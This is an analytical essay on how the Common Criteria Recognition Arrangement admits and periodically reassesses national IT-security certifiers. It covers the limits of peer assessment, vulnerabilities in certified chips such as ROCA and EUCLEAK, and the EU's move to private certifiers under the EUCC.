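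Singapore was admitted quickly, with 197 days between application and announcement if it applied as soon as its two years were up. Under the 2020 limits, preparation, a full-length visit and the ballot would take 117 of those days, leaving 80 for the subcommittee to meet, the experts to write their report and Singapore to correct any faults. It can't have had much to correct, unless the earlier rules were looser or the members gave it credit for its previous membership. There is some reason to doubt the second explanation, because the Infocomm Development Authority represented Singapore until 2015, whereas the Cyber Security Agency's *SCCS Updates* attributes the new certifier to the Cyber Security Agency.

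Qatar joined on the same day as Singapore but took more than four years longer to gain acceptance. Most of the difference probably arose before the assessment, since a shadow certification within the limits lasts about a year at most. A country that starts with no certifier has to hire and train staff, license a laboratory and find developers before it has any evaluations to show. Malaysia, which became a consuming member in March 2007, took about a year and a half to open its scheme and another three years to gain acceptance.

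### What past applicants have made public

The shadow team's report goes to the applicant and the members, and the procedure doesn't provide for publishing it. The portal announced the acceptance of Italy in October 2009, Turkey in November 2010 and Malaysia in November 2011 in one sentence each. These sentences gave the new number of authorizing schemes but no assessors' names or findings. Applicants have disclosed a few details.

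The most informative source is a list of amendments at the front of an Indian manual. On 2 May 2013, STQC made four changes to its description of the scheme to take account of recommendations from the "CCRA Shadow audit team". It included the assurance level in the scope of certification, showed the certifier's brief check of a security target on application in a flow diagram, and corrected a typographical mistake. It also addressed how the certifier should publish its decisions on high-level disagreements. Under the 2021 edition, the certifier sends these decisions to laboratories and its own staff at least every six months.

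Only the last change would make much difference to an evaluation, because it helps laboratories apply the same interpretation. The others are corrections an editor might make. But the certifier keeps many other manuals, and the team may have recommended more serious changes to its procedures for supervising evaluations. The Management Committee voted to accept India on 30 August 2013, 120 days after the amendment. The portal announced the result 17 days later, so the announcement dates for other countries may also be slightly later than the votes.

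In 2021, experts representing both the worldwide arrangement and the European SOG-IS agreement audited Poland's certifier, at the research institute NASK, and confirmed that it met the requirements for issuing certificates, according to NASK's *About us*. One team could therefore satisfy both agreements, so Poland didn't need a second visit. NASK doesn't identify the experts or describe any corrections.

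Acceptance took a surprisingly long time after the favorable audit. Even if the visit ended on the last day of 2021, more than 13 months passed before the portal announced the result. The procedure allows about ten months for the report, corrections and ballot. Poland may have overrun the deadline for corrections, or the file may have waited for meetings.

Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency said publicly that the certification authorities of Malaysia and India had assessed its scheme and reported that it met all requirements (Gulf Times, 2023). The agency dates Qatar's entry as a consuming member to 2015, a year earlier than the portal does. It mentioned no faults, which is unsurprising from a successful applicant. Its statement would also be accurate if the assessors had found several faults and Qatar had corrected them before the vote.

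Malaysia and India were fairly recent arrivals, having gained authorizing status in 2011 and 2013. In 2026 India took the chair of the Common Criteria Development Board, which publishes new versions of the standard, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). Experts from both countries knew what it takes to build a scheme from nothing. They had also learned what counts as adequate supervision partly from the teams that admitted their own countries. A Finnish ministry that accepts a Qatari certificate relies on Indian and Malaysian experts' judgment of Qatar, and on earlier experts' judgment of India and Malaysia. The portal did not name those earlier experts.

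## Periodic assessment of certifiers, and what follows a failure

Malaysian and Indian experts found that Qatar's certifier met the requirements before the other members admitted it in March 2023. By 2028 some of the staff they met will probably have left, and the certifier may have issued certificates that no foreign expert has examined. The members therefore plan to reassess one another's certifiers about every five years, through Voluntary Periodic Assessments. Article 6 and Annex D of the arrangement provide for these assessments, and a 2020 procedure sets out the steps.

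Sweden's certifier, CSEC, must also undergo periodic assessments. CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) gives their purpose as checking that a certifier's constitution (how it is set up) and procedures (how it works) still comply with the arrangement. A certifier can therefore pass with the same weaknesses it had five years earlier, as long as they don't breach a requirement.

### From consent to report

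The assessed state first agrees to the assessment in writing. Qualified participants then supply a team of at least two experts with much the same background as those who carry out shadow certifications. Because the members have admitted only three certifiers since 2014, most assessors with recent practice probably gained it in periodic assessments.

Before traveling, the experts read the certifier's written rules and start on a checklist of the arrangement's requirements. The visit may last no more than five working days, half the time allowed for a shadow certification. During the visit, the experts cover at least two certified products and interview at least four certifiers. They also check the records of at least one completed certification to see whether the staff followed their own procedures.

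The assessment fills the week for both experts. They have ten working days between them, and four two-hour interviews conducted together take up two of those days. The other eight have to cover the checklist, the product files, meetings with the host and any disagreement about the findings.

The interviews are probably a good use of the time. A certifier that has operated for some years should have more staff than a new applicant, and the experts can ask four of them the same technical question separately. CSEC's *007 Quality Manual* (2021) commits the Swedish certifier to a service that is repeatable whoever on its staff does the work. If four of its staff gave different answers about how much testing a firewall needs, that commitment would look doubtful.

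The experts review products that are already certified, which limits what they can correct. If they decide that the certifier should have sent a firewall's technical report back to the laboratory, 35 other governments may have been recognizing the certificate for years, and the criticism will mostly benefit later evaluations. Listings last five years, so a certificate issued just after one visit will normally be leaving the list when the next team arrives.

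The experts then decide whether the certifier complies. If they find faults, the certifier has six months to fix them. The other members have 75 days to comment on the outcome. After a shadow certification, they have the same 75 days to vote on the applicant, which needs every member's agreement. An existing certifier needs only to avoid serious objections, so a member government can let the comment period pass without reading the report.

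| | Shadow certification | Periodic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the members admit a certifier | About every five years afterwards |
| Starting point | The country applies | The country consents to a scheduled assessment |
| Length of visit | Up to two weeks | Up to five working days |
| Products | At least two candidate evaluations, some possibly unfinished | At least two certified products |
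| Interviews | Staff who handled the chosen evaluations | At least four certifiers |
| Time for corrections | Six months | Six months |
| Role of the other members | Unanimous vote within 75 days | Comments within 75 days |

### What the checklist covers

The checklist comes from two annexes to the arrangement. Annex B describes the certifier's job, which is to approve laboratories, monitor their evaluations, review their reports, protect sensitive information and publish results. Annex C covers the certifier as an organization, including its staff, records and handling of appeals.

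Annex C requires every certifier to have some form of quality manual. CSEC publishes its 51-page manual, which shows roughly what the experts compare with the checklist.

| Checklist item | What the Swedish manual provides |
|---|---|
| Open access | Services for all applicants in its field, without undue financial or other conditions |
| Impartiality | An independent unit within a government agency, whose permanent staff are civil servants |
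| Legal basis | A 2007 government ordinance, and a separate document on the laws that affect certification |
| Competent staff | Rules on qualifications, training and performance monitoring |
| Control of documents | Four levels of documents, of which staff use only the current versions |
| Records | Evidence that staff followed the procedures, and a list in each certification report of the rule versions used |
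| Laboratories and evaluations | Procedures for managing both, with technical oversight reports on the certifier's reviews |
| Confidentiality | Rules on protecting and distributing information |
| Complaints and appeals | A procedure for each |
| Internal checks | Internal audits, management reviews and a classification of nonconformities |
| Control of certificates | Full responsibility for granting, maintaining and withdrawing them |

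An expert can check many of these items at a desk, such as whether the manual exists and has a chapter on appeals. Other items need the certifier's records. For example, CSEC undertakes to answer laboratories' reports within the time it has agreed with the customer, and an expert can check whether it did so from the file of one certification. Judging the quality of CSEC's answers is much harder, because the expert has to understand the laboratory's analysis and know what a competent certifier would have questioned.

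The 2021 manual was already in its 48th issue, so CSEC evidently keeps it up to date. An up-to-date manual does not guarantee good product reviews, so the experts need to examine the manual and the product files together.

National accreditation bodies have already checked some certifiers against most of these requirements. Swedac, Sweden's national accreditation body, accredits CSEC under ISO/IEC 17065, which also requires a quality manual and covers subjects such as impartiality and complaints. CSEC expects periodic assessments to match the standard for the most part, but to go further by requiring a certifier to demonstrate technical competence in two actual certifications.

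If that is right, foreign experts add little by studying an accredited certifier's organization chart, and their week is better spent on the two products. But when a certifier relies on national law instead of accreditation, the visiting team may be the only outsiders who check whether its staff are free of commercial pressure or whether it keeps proper records. Those checks leave the team less time to examine the products.

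### What "voluntary" means

Members can assess a state's certification scheme only with that state's written consent, which it may withdraw during the assessment. The consent requirement fits an arrangement that no court will enforce. Some certifiers also belong to intelligence or defense agencies, which would be unlikely to give foreign officials a right of entry.

Article 17 of the 2000 text tied a certifier's continued status to a recent assessment. A state could refuse to receive the experts, but it could not count on refusing and still issuing recognized certificates for another decade. The procedure on the arrangement's website is likewise for qualified participants that are "scheduled to undergo" their assessment. In practice, then, a state may decline an assessment if it is willing to put its status at risk.

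The size of that risk depends on whether anyone acts on it. The pandemic made foreign visits difficult for much of 2020, when three or four assessments would ordinarily have fallen due. The portal carried no announcement, then or later, of a certifier losing its status over a late assessment. The members may have assessed certifiers remotely or waited. Waiting would have been sensible, but it would also mean that they are willing to relax the link between assessment and status.

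The government's right to withdraw midway is more troubling. If a certifier's director learns during the visit that the experts think the staff missed serious flaws in both products, the government can end the visit early. The other members would learn that something had gone wrong and would presumably ask why, but they would have no completed assessment to act on.

A government has good reasons not to abandon an assessment visit. Developers pay for certification largely because foreign buyers accept the result, and they would have little use for a scheme whose certificates other countries had begun to doubt. An abandoned visit might also alarm the other members more than a critical report followed by six months of corrections. These incentives are weaker for a state with few customers. If it already wonders whether its certifier is worth the money, a difficult assessment may convince it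 that the certifier is not.

Article 16 lets such a state withdraw without giving a reason. If it does, the members do not have to decide whether the certifier failed.

### Once in five years

Under Article 6, assessments of a certifier should be no more than five years apart. The procedure instead makes five years the minimum interval, because a certifier should undergo no more than one assessment in that time.

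Taken literally, the two rules allow only one date for each assessment, because Article 6 requires it within five years of the last one and the procedure rules out anything sooner. A certifier assessed on 1 June 2021 had to be assessed again on exactly 1 June 2026. The members presumably aim for roughly five years and don't worry about a few months either way. Article 6 protects the governments that rely on a certifier from having to trust an old assessment, while the procedure protects the certifier from overly frequent visits.

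If the two rules conflict, an article of the arrangement should take precedence over a procedure that implements it. A scheduler who follows only the procedure could let six or seven years pass without breaking its terms.

If the interval runs from admission, Singapore's certifier was due for its first periodic assessment by January 2024, Poland's is due in February 2028, and Qatar's is due in March 2028. Common Criteria has not posted any news about whether Singapore's assessment took place.

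A small certifier can also change a lot in the five years between assessments. It could lose its two best people in the second year and issue poorly reviewed certificates for the next three. Another member that noticed could raise particular certificates under the arrangement's rules on disagreements, but governments that accept certificates to avoid repeating the work have little occasion to notice such problems.

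### How much work the assessments require

Common Criteria lists 18 members as issuing certificates, and each has one certifier to assess. The calculation below assumes that a team of two assesses each certifier once every five years, with a visit of the full five days.

| | In five years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 18 | 3.6 |
| Expert places | 36 | 7.2 |
| Expert-days on site, at most | 180 | 36 |

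If the expert places were shared equally, each issuing member would fill two in five years, or ten working days abroad. Not every issuing member can supply experts. If only 12 could, each would fill three places.

Preparation and report writing take additional time. Even if every expert spent ten days on them, the total would be 540 days in five years, or 108 a year. That is about half the annual working time of one official, spread over 18 countries. The assessments give 36 governments their main evidence that they can continue to trust one another's certifiers.

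The members could clearly spend more time on visits. On the same assumptions, doubling the length of every visit would bring the total to 144 days a year. The five-day limit probably has more to do with the demands on the people involved than with the total time. Experienced certifiers have their own evaluations to supervise, and a small certifier that spends a week answering visitors' questions gets little else done.

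The calculation also assumes one certifier per country, which no longer holds in the European Union. Under EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, private companies take over certification. A government body must license and oversee those that want their certificates recognized under the arrangement. CSEC, which now has this role in Sweden, expects the private certifiers it licenses to take part in its periodic assessments. The experts may review at least one certificate from each company, interview its certifiers and visit its offices.

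A country with six private certifiers would then have at least six certificates to review, compared with the present minimum of two products. In a one-week visit, two experts would have less than two person-days for each company, even if they spent no time on the government body. CSEC suggests a revised procedure could cover every private certifier or a sample recommended by the assessment team. A sample would keep the visit to a week but leave some companies without a visit from foreign experts for ten years or longer.

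### After a verdict of "noncompliant"

If the experts find that a certifier has been approving weak technical reports and judge it "noncompliant", they can't remove it from the list, because the Management Committee decides its status.

It is less clear which voting rule the committee would apply. It normally decides by majority but must be unanimous to accept a certifier, and it is debatable whether letting a failed certifier continue counts as "acceptance". If it does, a single member could block the decision.

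| Possible rule | What ends the certifier's status | Effect of the assessed state's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| A majority can remove a certifier | 19 of 36 votes | Seldom decisive |
| Removal requires unanimity | 36 of 36 votes | A veto |
| Continued acceptance requires unanimity | One vote against | None if any other member objects |

A simple majority is the most natural reading, because removing a certifier is not among the decisions that required unanimity in the 2000 text. It is also practical, since a unanimity rule would let a government protect its own failed certifier, and letting any member end another's status alone would make political disputes more likely in a technical process. But a majority rule favors existing certifiers, because one government can keep an applicant out, while 19 would have to agree to remove a certifier that had become worse than that applicant.

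It is also unclear whether the assessed state may vote. Read literally, the rule of one vote per country includes a country whose certifier has just failed. Under a majority rule, this would matter only in a very close ballot. If the other 35 members voted 18 to 17 for removal, the assessed state could block it by voting against and creating a tie. If it had to abstain, the 18 votes would be enough to remove its certifier.

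Members might never vote against a certifier that fails its assessment. Each issuing member should itself be assessed within five years, so it has another reason to treat a fellow member's failure as something that time and advice can fix. Consuming members don't have this reason, but few of them have the staff to dispute a certifier's claim that it has improved.

If the dispute procedure in Article 11 brings no agreement, a government may stop recognizing the affected certificates without the consent of 18 other governments.

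If the experts found a badly reviewed firewall, "affected" might mean that firewall's certificate, every certificate the same staff handled, or everything the certifier had issued since its last good assessment. The case for the broadest reading is stronger when the flaw in the certifier's work is more widespread. But the experts have examined perhaps two products, so a government that rejected the rest would be inferring that those were badly reviewed too.

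Each government decides for itself whether to keep recognizing a certifier's work. If Japan stopped while Finland continued, a developer's certificate would satisfy buyers in Finland but not in Japan. The committee accepted a similar division in September 2010, when some countries outside the arrangement were running their own Common Criteria schemes. Common Criteria announced that the members were sharing information about these schemes and discussing the consequences, and that each government could then act as it saw fit.

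Withdrawing recognition would hurt a certifier whose customers sell abroad, and several large buying countries acting together could put it out of business without a formal vote. This sanction is still less binding than those that back some peer reviews in aviation and finance. No government has to use it, and one that does risks a quarrel with an ally over a product it may hardly use.

Most certifiers that receive a bad report are probably never formally removed. A willing certifier can use the six months allowed for remedies to hire staff, rewrite a procedure or review old files again, and an unwilling one can leave under Article 16. Formal removals should therefore be rare if the assessments work well, but they would be equally rare if experts avoided harsh verdicts.

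### Why outsiders can rarely tell

There seems to be no public record of a failed or suspended certifier. The portal's news page, which covers March 2009 to December 2025, has announcements of seven certifiers' admission and of the voluntary changes by Singapore, Britain and New Zealand, but none of a certifier failing an assessment or losing its status as a result.

The same page doesn't report any successful assessments either. There were between 12 and 18 certifiers throughout those years, so at one assessment every five years, some 40 to 60 should have fallen due. The absence of reported failures is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred.

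Assessment reports fall under "RA in Confidence" (RA presumably stands for "recognition arrangement"), the arrangement's marking for information that should stay among its members. All 36 governments can therefore learn how a certifier did, including those that only accept certificates, but developers, private buyers and researchers can't.

There are legitimate reasons for the secrecy. To explain why a certifier's review was inadequate, the experts may need to describe a weakness in a product that thousands of offices still use, or a design the developer considers a trade secret. Certifiers may also speak more openly about their mistakes if they don't expect the press to report them. A state that can refuse the visit would probably do so more often if the result were public.

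Most of these concerns apply only to the details of an assessment. The members could publish the date of each assessment, the assessors' countries and the verdict without revealing anything about a product such as a firewall. This would show whether they keep to the five-year interval and whether any certifier has ever needed the six months. The remaining objection is that publication could embarrass governments, which matters because they take part by consent.

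Signs of an assessment may still reach the public. A certifier might record in its manuals that it changed a rule after an assessment, as India's did after its shadow certification, or an issuing member might suddenly become a consuming one. But a change of status can have several causes, and usually only the government concerned explains it. Britain's account of why it stopped issuing certificates is plausible, but no assessment has been published that would let anyone outside the member governments check it.

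Developers have the most immediate use for the missing information, because they can choose among schemes. A firewall company deciding where to apply can look up CSEC's fees and read its quality manual, but it can't find out when foreign experts last assessed CSEC or any other scheme, or what they concluded.

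## How much a passed assessment says about certified products

If the firewall company learned that foreign experts had assessed CSEC last year and judged it compliant, it would know something about CSEC. To conclude anything about the firewalls CSEC certifies, the company would have to make several further inferences, and the experts check only the early ones.

### From a sound certifier to a sound firewall

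Trusting a certified firewall because its certifier passed an assessment involves three inferences. The first is that the certifier supervises its laboratories well in general, because it followed its procedures in the files the experts read. The second is that good supervision makes the laboratories' results reliable, and the third is that reliable results mean the firewall does what its security target claims.

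| Step | What has to be true | What the assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | The certifier followed its rules in the files under review | Test it, by reading the files and interviewing staff |
| Supervision | The certifier supervises its other evaluations equally well | Infer it from a few products and interviews |
| Laboratories | The evaluators' results are right | Assume it, relying on accreditation and licensing |
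| Product | The firewall meets the claims in its security target | Nothing |

Under the CCRA's procedure for new certifiers, the experts are to apply the principles that the certifier uses to oversee its laboratories. This seems to mean that they check the certifier much as it checks a laboratory, by reading what it wrote and asking for its reasons. The certifier and the experts can therefore both miss a laboratory's mistake if it leaves no trace in the laboratory's report.

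Punit Patel evaluated network and server products at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who types a wrong password into a device over an encrypted connection. A recording of the traffic shows only an encrypted exchange and a closed connection. The device may have rejected the password or dropped the connection for an unrelated reason. The certifier has to rely on the evaluator's notes to tell which, and the foreign expert has to rely on the certifier.

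Other mistakes are easier to catch. A security target may list twelve combinations of encryption algorithms when the device offers nine, and a laboratory that runs the standard tests will notice. Certifiers also catch some mistakes. Patel found a published security target whose revision history shows that the developer enlarged the evaluated part of the product in response to the certifier's observations. Assessors hope to find this kind of intervention in a file, and it supports the inference that good supervision leads to better evaluations. However, Patel worked at one laboratory under one scheme and makes no claim about how often any of these failures occur.

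Even a faultless evaluation covers only one version of a product in one configuration. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera with a Norwegian certificate. Its certification report assumes that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. Even if assessors found that the certifier had handled this file correctly, an office that plugged the camera into an ordinary network would learn little from the certificate.

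### Two products out of several hundred

A periodic assessment covers at least two certified products, which is a smaller sample for some certifiers than for others. The yearly totals in Applus+ Laboratories' *CC Statistics 2024*, which combines the arrangement's public list with the certifiers' own websites, add up to 1,976 certificates for 2020 to 2024. The numbers below are calculated from that total and each scheme's share, which the report rounds to a whole percentage.

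| Scheme | Share of certificates | Approximate number in five years | Two products as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 19% | 375 | 0.5% |
| Netherlands | 18% | 356 | 0.6% |
| United States | 15% | 296 | 0.7% |
| Sweden | 5% | 99 | 2% |
| Malaysia | 1% | 20 | 10% |

Because of the rounding, Malaysia's true number could be from about 10 to 30. If each of the 18 issuing members had one assessment in those five years and the experts read the files of only the minimum two products per assessment, they read the files of 36 products, or just under 2% of the total.

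The chance that the experts pick a badly reviewed evaluation depends mainly on how many files they read, so it matters less that they covered a much larger share of Malaysia's files than of France's. Suppose a certifier reviewed one evaluation in ten badly and the experts picked two files at random. They would have a 19% chance of picking at least one bad file in France, and just over 19% in Malaysia, where two of the 20 files would be bad.

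| Share of evaluations badly reviewed | Chance that two random files include a bad one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% |

The experts would have to read about 29 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad file if one in ten is bad. Two people can't do that in five days, and 29 files may be more than Malaysia produces in five years. The calculation also favors the experts by assuming that they recognize any bad review they read and that the certifier doesn't influence which files they see.

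Some faults affect nearly every file a certifier handles. If its rules don't require anyone to question a laboratory's vulnerability analysis, or if it never trained its staff to do so, checking two files will probably be enough to reveal the problem, and the four interviews also help. A passed assessment is therefore decent evidence that the certifier has no fault affecting all its work, but poor evidence against occasional lapses or one weak reviewer on a large staff.

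If a small certifier goes a year without issuing a certificate, assessors have little recent work to read and its staff get little practice. According to Applus+ Laboratories, Qatar issued one certificate in 2024, while Singapore, Turkey and India issued none, down from eight, five and three in 2023. These figures may miss certificates that the certifiers were slow to publish.

### Vulnerabilities in certified products

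If the whole chain of inference held, certified products should have few flaws that evaluators could have found. Janovsky and colleagues, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, built a tool to look for such flaws. They collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, and their software compared each product's name, vendor and version with the National Vulnerability Database, a US catalogue of publicly known security flaws. When they checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

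The tool linked 362 of the 5,356 certificates, about 7%, to at least one known vulnerability. The true number is probably higher, because not every flaw gets into the database. Smart card makers, for instance, seldom report flaws there. But some of the flaws were in parts of the product that the laboratory had not agreed to evaluate. The researchers reasonably counted these too, because most buyers think the certificate covers the whole product.

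About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. An evaluator might have found some of them, but a laboratory with a fixed budget can't be expected to find everything that others find in later years. The 41% that were already public look worse for the evaluators, who are supposed to search public sources for known weaknesses even at EAL1. But the developer may have patched those flaws before the evaluation, and readers usually can't tell from the public documents.

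In one case that is harder to excuse, a developer issued an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public beforehand. Perhaps the laboratory knew about them and had judged them harmless in the evaluated configuration. Otherwise, the certifier should have asked what the laboratory's vulnerability search had found, and a foreign expert reading the file could have noticed that the certifier hadn't asked.

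Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether deeper evaluation is associated with better security. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to zero when two things are unrelated. For this test, they excluded smart cards and counted only vulnerabilities disclosed while the certificate was valid.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
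|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing by the laboratory | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Products certified at higher assurance levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as the others, but less severe ones. This is some evidence that the laboratories' work matters. However, developers who pay for a thorough evaluation may have been more careful from the start, and different kinds of products tend to have different assurance levels, so either could also explain the difference.

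None of this isolates the effect of peer assessment, because the study didn't compare certifiers with one another or with a group of unassessed certifiers. A simple ranking of schemes by vulnerabilities would mislead, since the schemes certify different kinds of products. In 2024, all 73 American certificates in the Applus+ count were for products that followed a protection profile without an assurance level, while 56 of the 74 French ones were at EAL5 or EAL6, where chips predominate. Comparing one certifier's record before and after an assessment would be more informative. Researchers could attempt this with the Masaryk data if the members published the assessment dates.

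### Flaws in certified chips

The best-known failures of Common Criteria evaluation concern chips made by the German company Infineon. In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (ROCA), by Matus Nemec and colleagues, showed that an Infineon software library generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. To save time, Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure, and an attacker who knew the structure could calculate the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that this would take at most 97 days of processor time for a 1,024-bit key and about 141 years for a 2,048-bit key. An attacker could finish much sooner by dividing the work among thousands of processors.

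Two of the discoverers, Petr Svenda and Vashek Matyas, later helped build sec-certs, a tool that shows how far the library had spread. It linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16, though not every reference means that a product contains the weak library. Germany had certified some of the chips, and France had certified Estonia's national identity card. An Austrian organization had warned other EU countries in June 2017, but its memo named two other products. Estonia's government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

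In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab described EUCLEAK, a second flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software. One step in producing a digital signature took slightly more or less time depending on a secret number. With a few minutes' physical access to a chip, Roche could measure its electromagnetic emissions and later reconstruct the private key. He demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a small device used to log in to online accounts, and could have made a working copy of it. By his count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

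Laboratories that evaluate a card usually rely on the existing certificate for its chip, so those were not 80 independent searches. Still, it is hard to blame so many evaluations on one careless laboratory or one lax certifier. More likely, evaluators in general weren't looking closely at that step of the calculation. Peer assessment is badly suited to finding such a gap because the experts compare a certifier's work with what they would accept in their own schemes. If nobody there looks for the flaw either, the experts will see nothing wrong.

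ROCA and EUCLEAK are weaker evidence about the arrangement itself. Both flaws affected security chips, which manufacturers usually have certified well above EAL2. Without a collaborative protection profile, other members recognise certificates only up to EAL2. A laboratory working at that level doesn't examine source code and would have had little chance of finding either flaw. The two cases do show that evaluators can miss a serious flaw even when they have the source code and are required to attack the product with considerable skill.

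A less famous flaw, Minerva (2019), is more relevant to supervision. It allowed attackers to recover a key from a French-certified smart card by timing its signatures. The card used a cryptographic library that France had also certified. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the library's security target described a secure set of functions and a fast set, and the fast set had no protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use. The card's developer had probably used the fast set by mistake. A certifier who had read the library's security target could have suspected this without any new mathematics and asked the laboratory which set the card used. Assessors reviewing that file could then have checked whether the certifier had asked.

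### What the members promised

Defenders of peer assessment can reply that it was never meant to find flaws in products. The preamble to the Common Criteria text of 2000 states that even carefully written criteria can't cover every eventuality, and that applying them and overseeing their use take expert judgment. The members therefore planned to build trust in each other's technical judgment and to keep their decisions broadly consistent through open discussion. On this view, an assessment succeeds if, for example, a Japanese certifier visiting Sweden finds that the Swedes ask the questions a Japanese certifier would ask, even if a certified product has a flaw that no certifier would have caught.

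That is a fair answer to ROCA and EUCLEAK, but the members promised somewhat more than comparable judgment. The first objective in the same preamble is that laboratories perform evaluations to "high and consistent standards" and that the results contribute significantly to confidence in products. The glossary defines a periodic assessment as a way of establishing that a certifier's evaluations and certifications still meet the arrangement's requirements, so the assessment also covers the laboratories' work.

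The assessments also don't measure very well whether certifiers' judgments are comparable. The obvious test would be to give two certifiers the same technical report, with known weaknesses, and see whether they raise the same objections. The procedures for shadow certification and periodic assessment don't provide for this. The visiting experts judge how the host handled its own cases against the practice they are used to at home.

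### Why the members reduced recognition

In 2014, the governments that receive the assessment reports cut general recognition from EAL4 to EAL2. The cut can be read as their judgment of how much a passed assessment shows about certified products, though other readings are possible. It followed a vision statement for the arrangement's future that the Management Committee had agreed on in Paris on 17 September 2012.

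Some people in the industry took this as an admission of distrust. Gerald Krummeck, who ran the German laboratory of the evaluation company atsec, wrote in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some nations had apparently concluded that they couldn't trust others' certificates up to the levels accepted before. He inferred this from the vision statement's emphasis on objective and repeatable results. A year later, another post on the company's blog, atsec (2013), blamed the arrangement's management. It criticized the members for never specifying how technically competent certifiers and laboratories must be, and for lacking detailed procedures for overseeing them to ensure comparable results. If so, the peer assessments of the time couldn't show that EAL4 meant the same thing in two countries.

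A reader who commented on Krummeck's post offered a more mundane explanation. Evaluations took so much time, effort and money that developers had often stopped selling or supporting a product by the time it was certified, and the people running the American scheme wanted government buyers to have certified products that were still on the market. The CCRA's account of the change is closer to the reader's explanation. It describes growing interest in having governments, vendors and laboratories write protection profiles together, so that several countries could use them for procurement.

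Laboratories and governments both had interests of their own. A laboratory earns more from a long evaluation than a short one, and governments were unlikely to say publicly that they distrusted an ally's certifier.

The new rules may be the best guide to what the members thought. The members continued to recognize components up to EAL4 when a product follows a collaborative profile. This exception would have made little sense if they had believed that some certifiers were unable to supervise an evaluation at that depth. They apparently trusted other certifiers to check that a laboratory had run a specified list of tests, but were less willing to accept whatever a laboratory and its certifier had together decided was enough. The two explanations are compatible here, because specified tests are cheaper and require less trust in anyone's judgment.

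The members had been able to assess one another for well over a decade, yet they chose not to keep recognizing EAL4 on the basis of those assessments alone. This may be the most informative evidence available, since they had access to reports that outsiders have never seen. The reports may still have been favorable, but too vague to settle whether two certifiers would reach the same decision.

Under the separate SOG-IS agreement, a smaller group of European governments continued to accept one another's certificates for smart cards and similar devices at levels far above EAL4, with additional requirements for the certifiers and laboratories involved. Apparently, a few states with similar industries and a narrow range of products could maintain more trust in one another than the worldwide membership could.

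Krummeck also objected to the remedy, arguing that no list of tests can anticipate every product and that an evaluator who only works through a checklist will miss what is specific to that product. His critic replied that the vulnerability analysis would still leave room for judgment. In a peer assessment, a visiting expert can compare the file with the tests a profile prescribes and see what is missing. But the vulnerability analysis, where a skilled evaluator adds the most, remains as hard to assess as before.

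Collaborative protection profiles, the replacement, were also slow to arrive. In August 2013, atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the arrangement's website, none of them collaborative. Many developers have kept paying for deeper evaluation than the arrangement recognises. Applus+ Laboratories counted 186 certificates at EAL4 or above for 2024, nearly half the year's total.

### Buying rules

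A fully recognized certificate may still not get a product into the market its developer wants. The United States has the most important rule of this kind. Its scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), also enforces CNSSP 11, the policy on which commercial security products may be used in national security systems. *US NIAP Overview*, a presentation by NIAP's director (Rolf, 2025), lists this role among NIAP's tasks. According to Patel, a developer that wants to sell into those systems needs certification against one of NIAP's own protection profiles, of which there were 52 in March 2025.

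NIAP no longer uses assurance levels. A product must match its profile exactly, so NIAP doesn't accept a Dutch EAL4+ certificate that claims no such profile, however well the Dutch certifier did its work. NIAP also requires the developer to obtain one certificate from NIST, the American standards institute, for the product's cryptographic algorithms and another for the source of its random numbers. If an agency wants to use the product in a layered system that protects classified information, the developer must go through a further approval process, which may make some of the profile's optional features compulsory.

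None of this breaches the arrangement, which doesn't oblige anyone to buy and exempts classified uses. Exact profiles also make products easier to compare. But under the rule, eligibility depends first on the profile, so the quality of the certifier may matter little to a sale.

Developers may have to pay for two evaluations if they want to reach both buyers who ask for an assurance level and buyers who ask for a protection profile. In October 2021, Canada certified Fortinet's firewalls with FortiOS 6.2.7 at EAL4+. Three months later, it issued another certificate for the same version, for compliance with a protection profile. Fortinet probably had customers of both kinds. Distrust of a foreign certifier can't be the reason, because Canada issued both certificates.

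Certification has become rather regional alongside such rules, possibly because of them. Applus+ Laboratories found that 43% of the profile-based certificates in Europe in 2024 used a profile for security chips, while 42% of those in North America used one for network devices. In Asia and Australia, two South Korean national profiles, for database encryption and for single sign-on, accounted for 24%. Local industries explain part of this pattern, since Europe's chip makers would need a chip profile whatever governments required.

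## Government certifiers and private certifiers

EU law has also replaced the national Common Criteria schemes of EU countries with a single European scheme, the EUCC, and since 27 February 2026 the national schemes can no longer issue new certificates. The EUCC lets private companies certify products and lets a country have any number of certifiers. The members of the worldwide arrangement had ruled out both in 2006, so they had to find a way around their own rule or stop recognizing many European certificates.

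### The rule of 2006

When two consuming members wanted to start issuing certificates, the question arose of whether a country could have several certifiers or a purely commercial one. The Management Committee decided against both on 18 September 2006, the same day it introduced the two-year wait for prospective issuers. CCRA's one-page *Multiple CBs within one country / Commercial CBs* (2006) gives the reasons.

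The committee admitted that some clauses of the arrangement would have allowed private certifiers. It relied instead on the preamble, which emphasizes open discussion, and on the general sense of the text. Only government bodies can be members, and similar limits apply to the committees and working groups, so a company could meet every written standard and still be excluded from those discussions. The Executive Subcommittee concluded that the arrangement needs trust between governmental organizations "in addition to compliance with certain standards".

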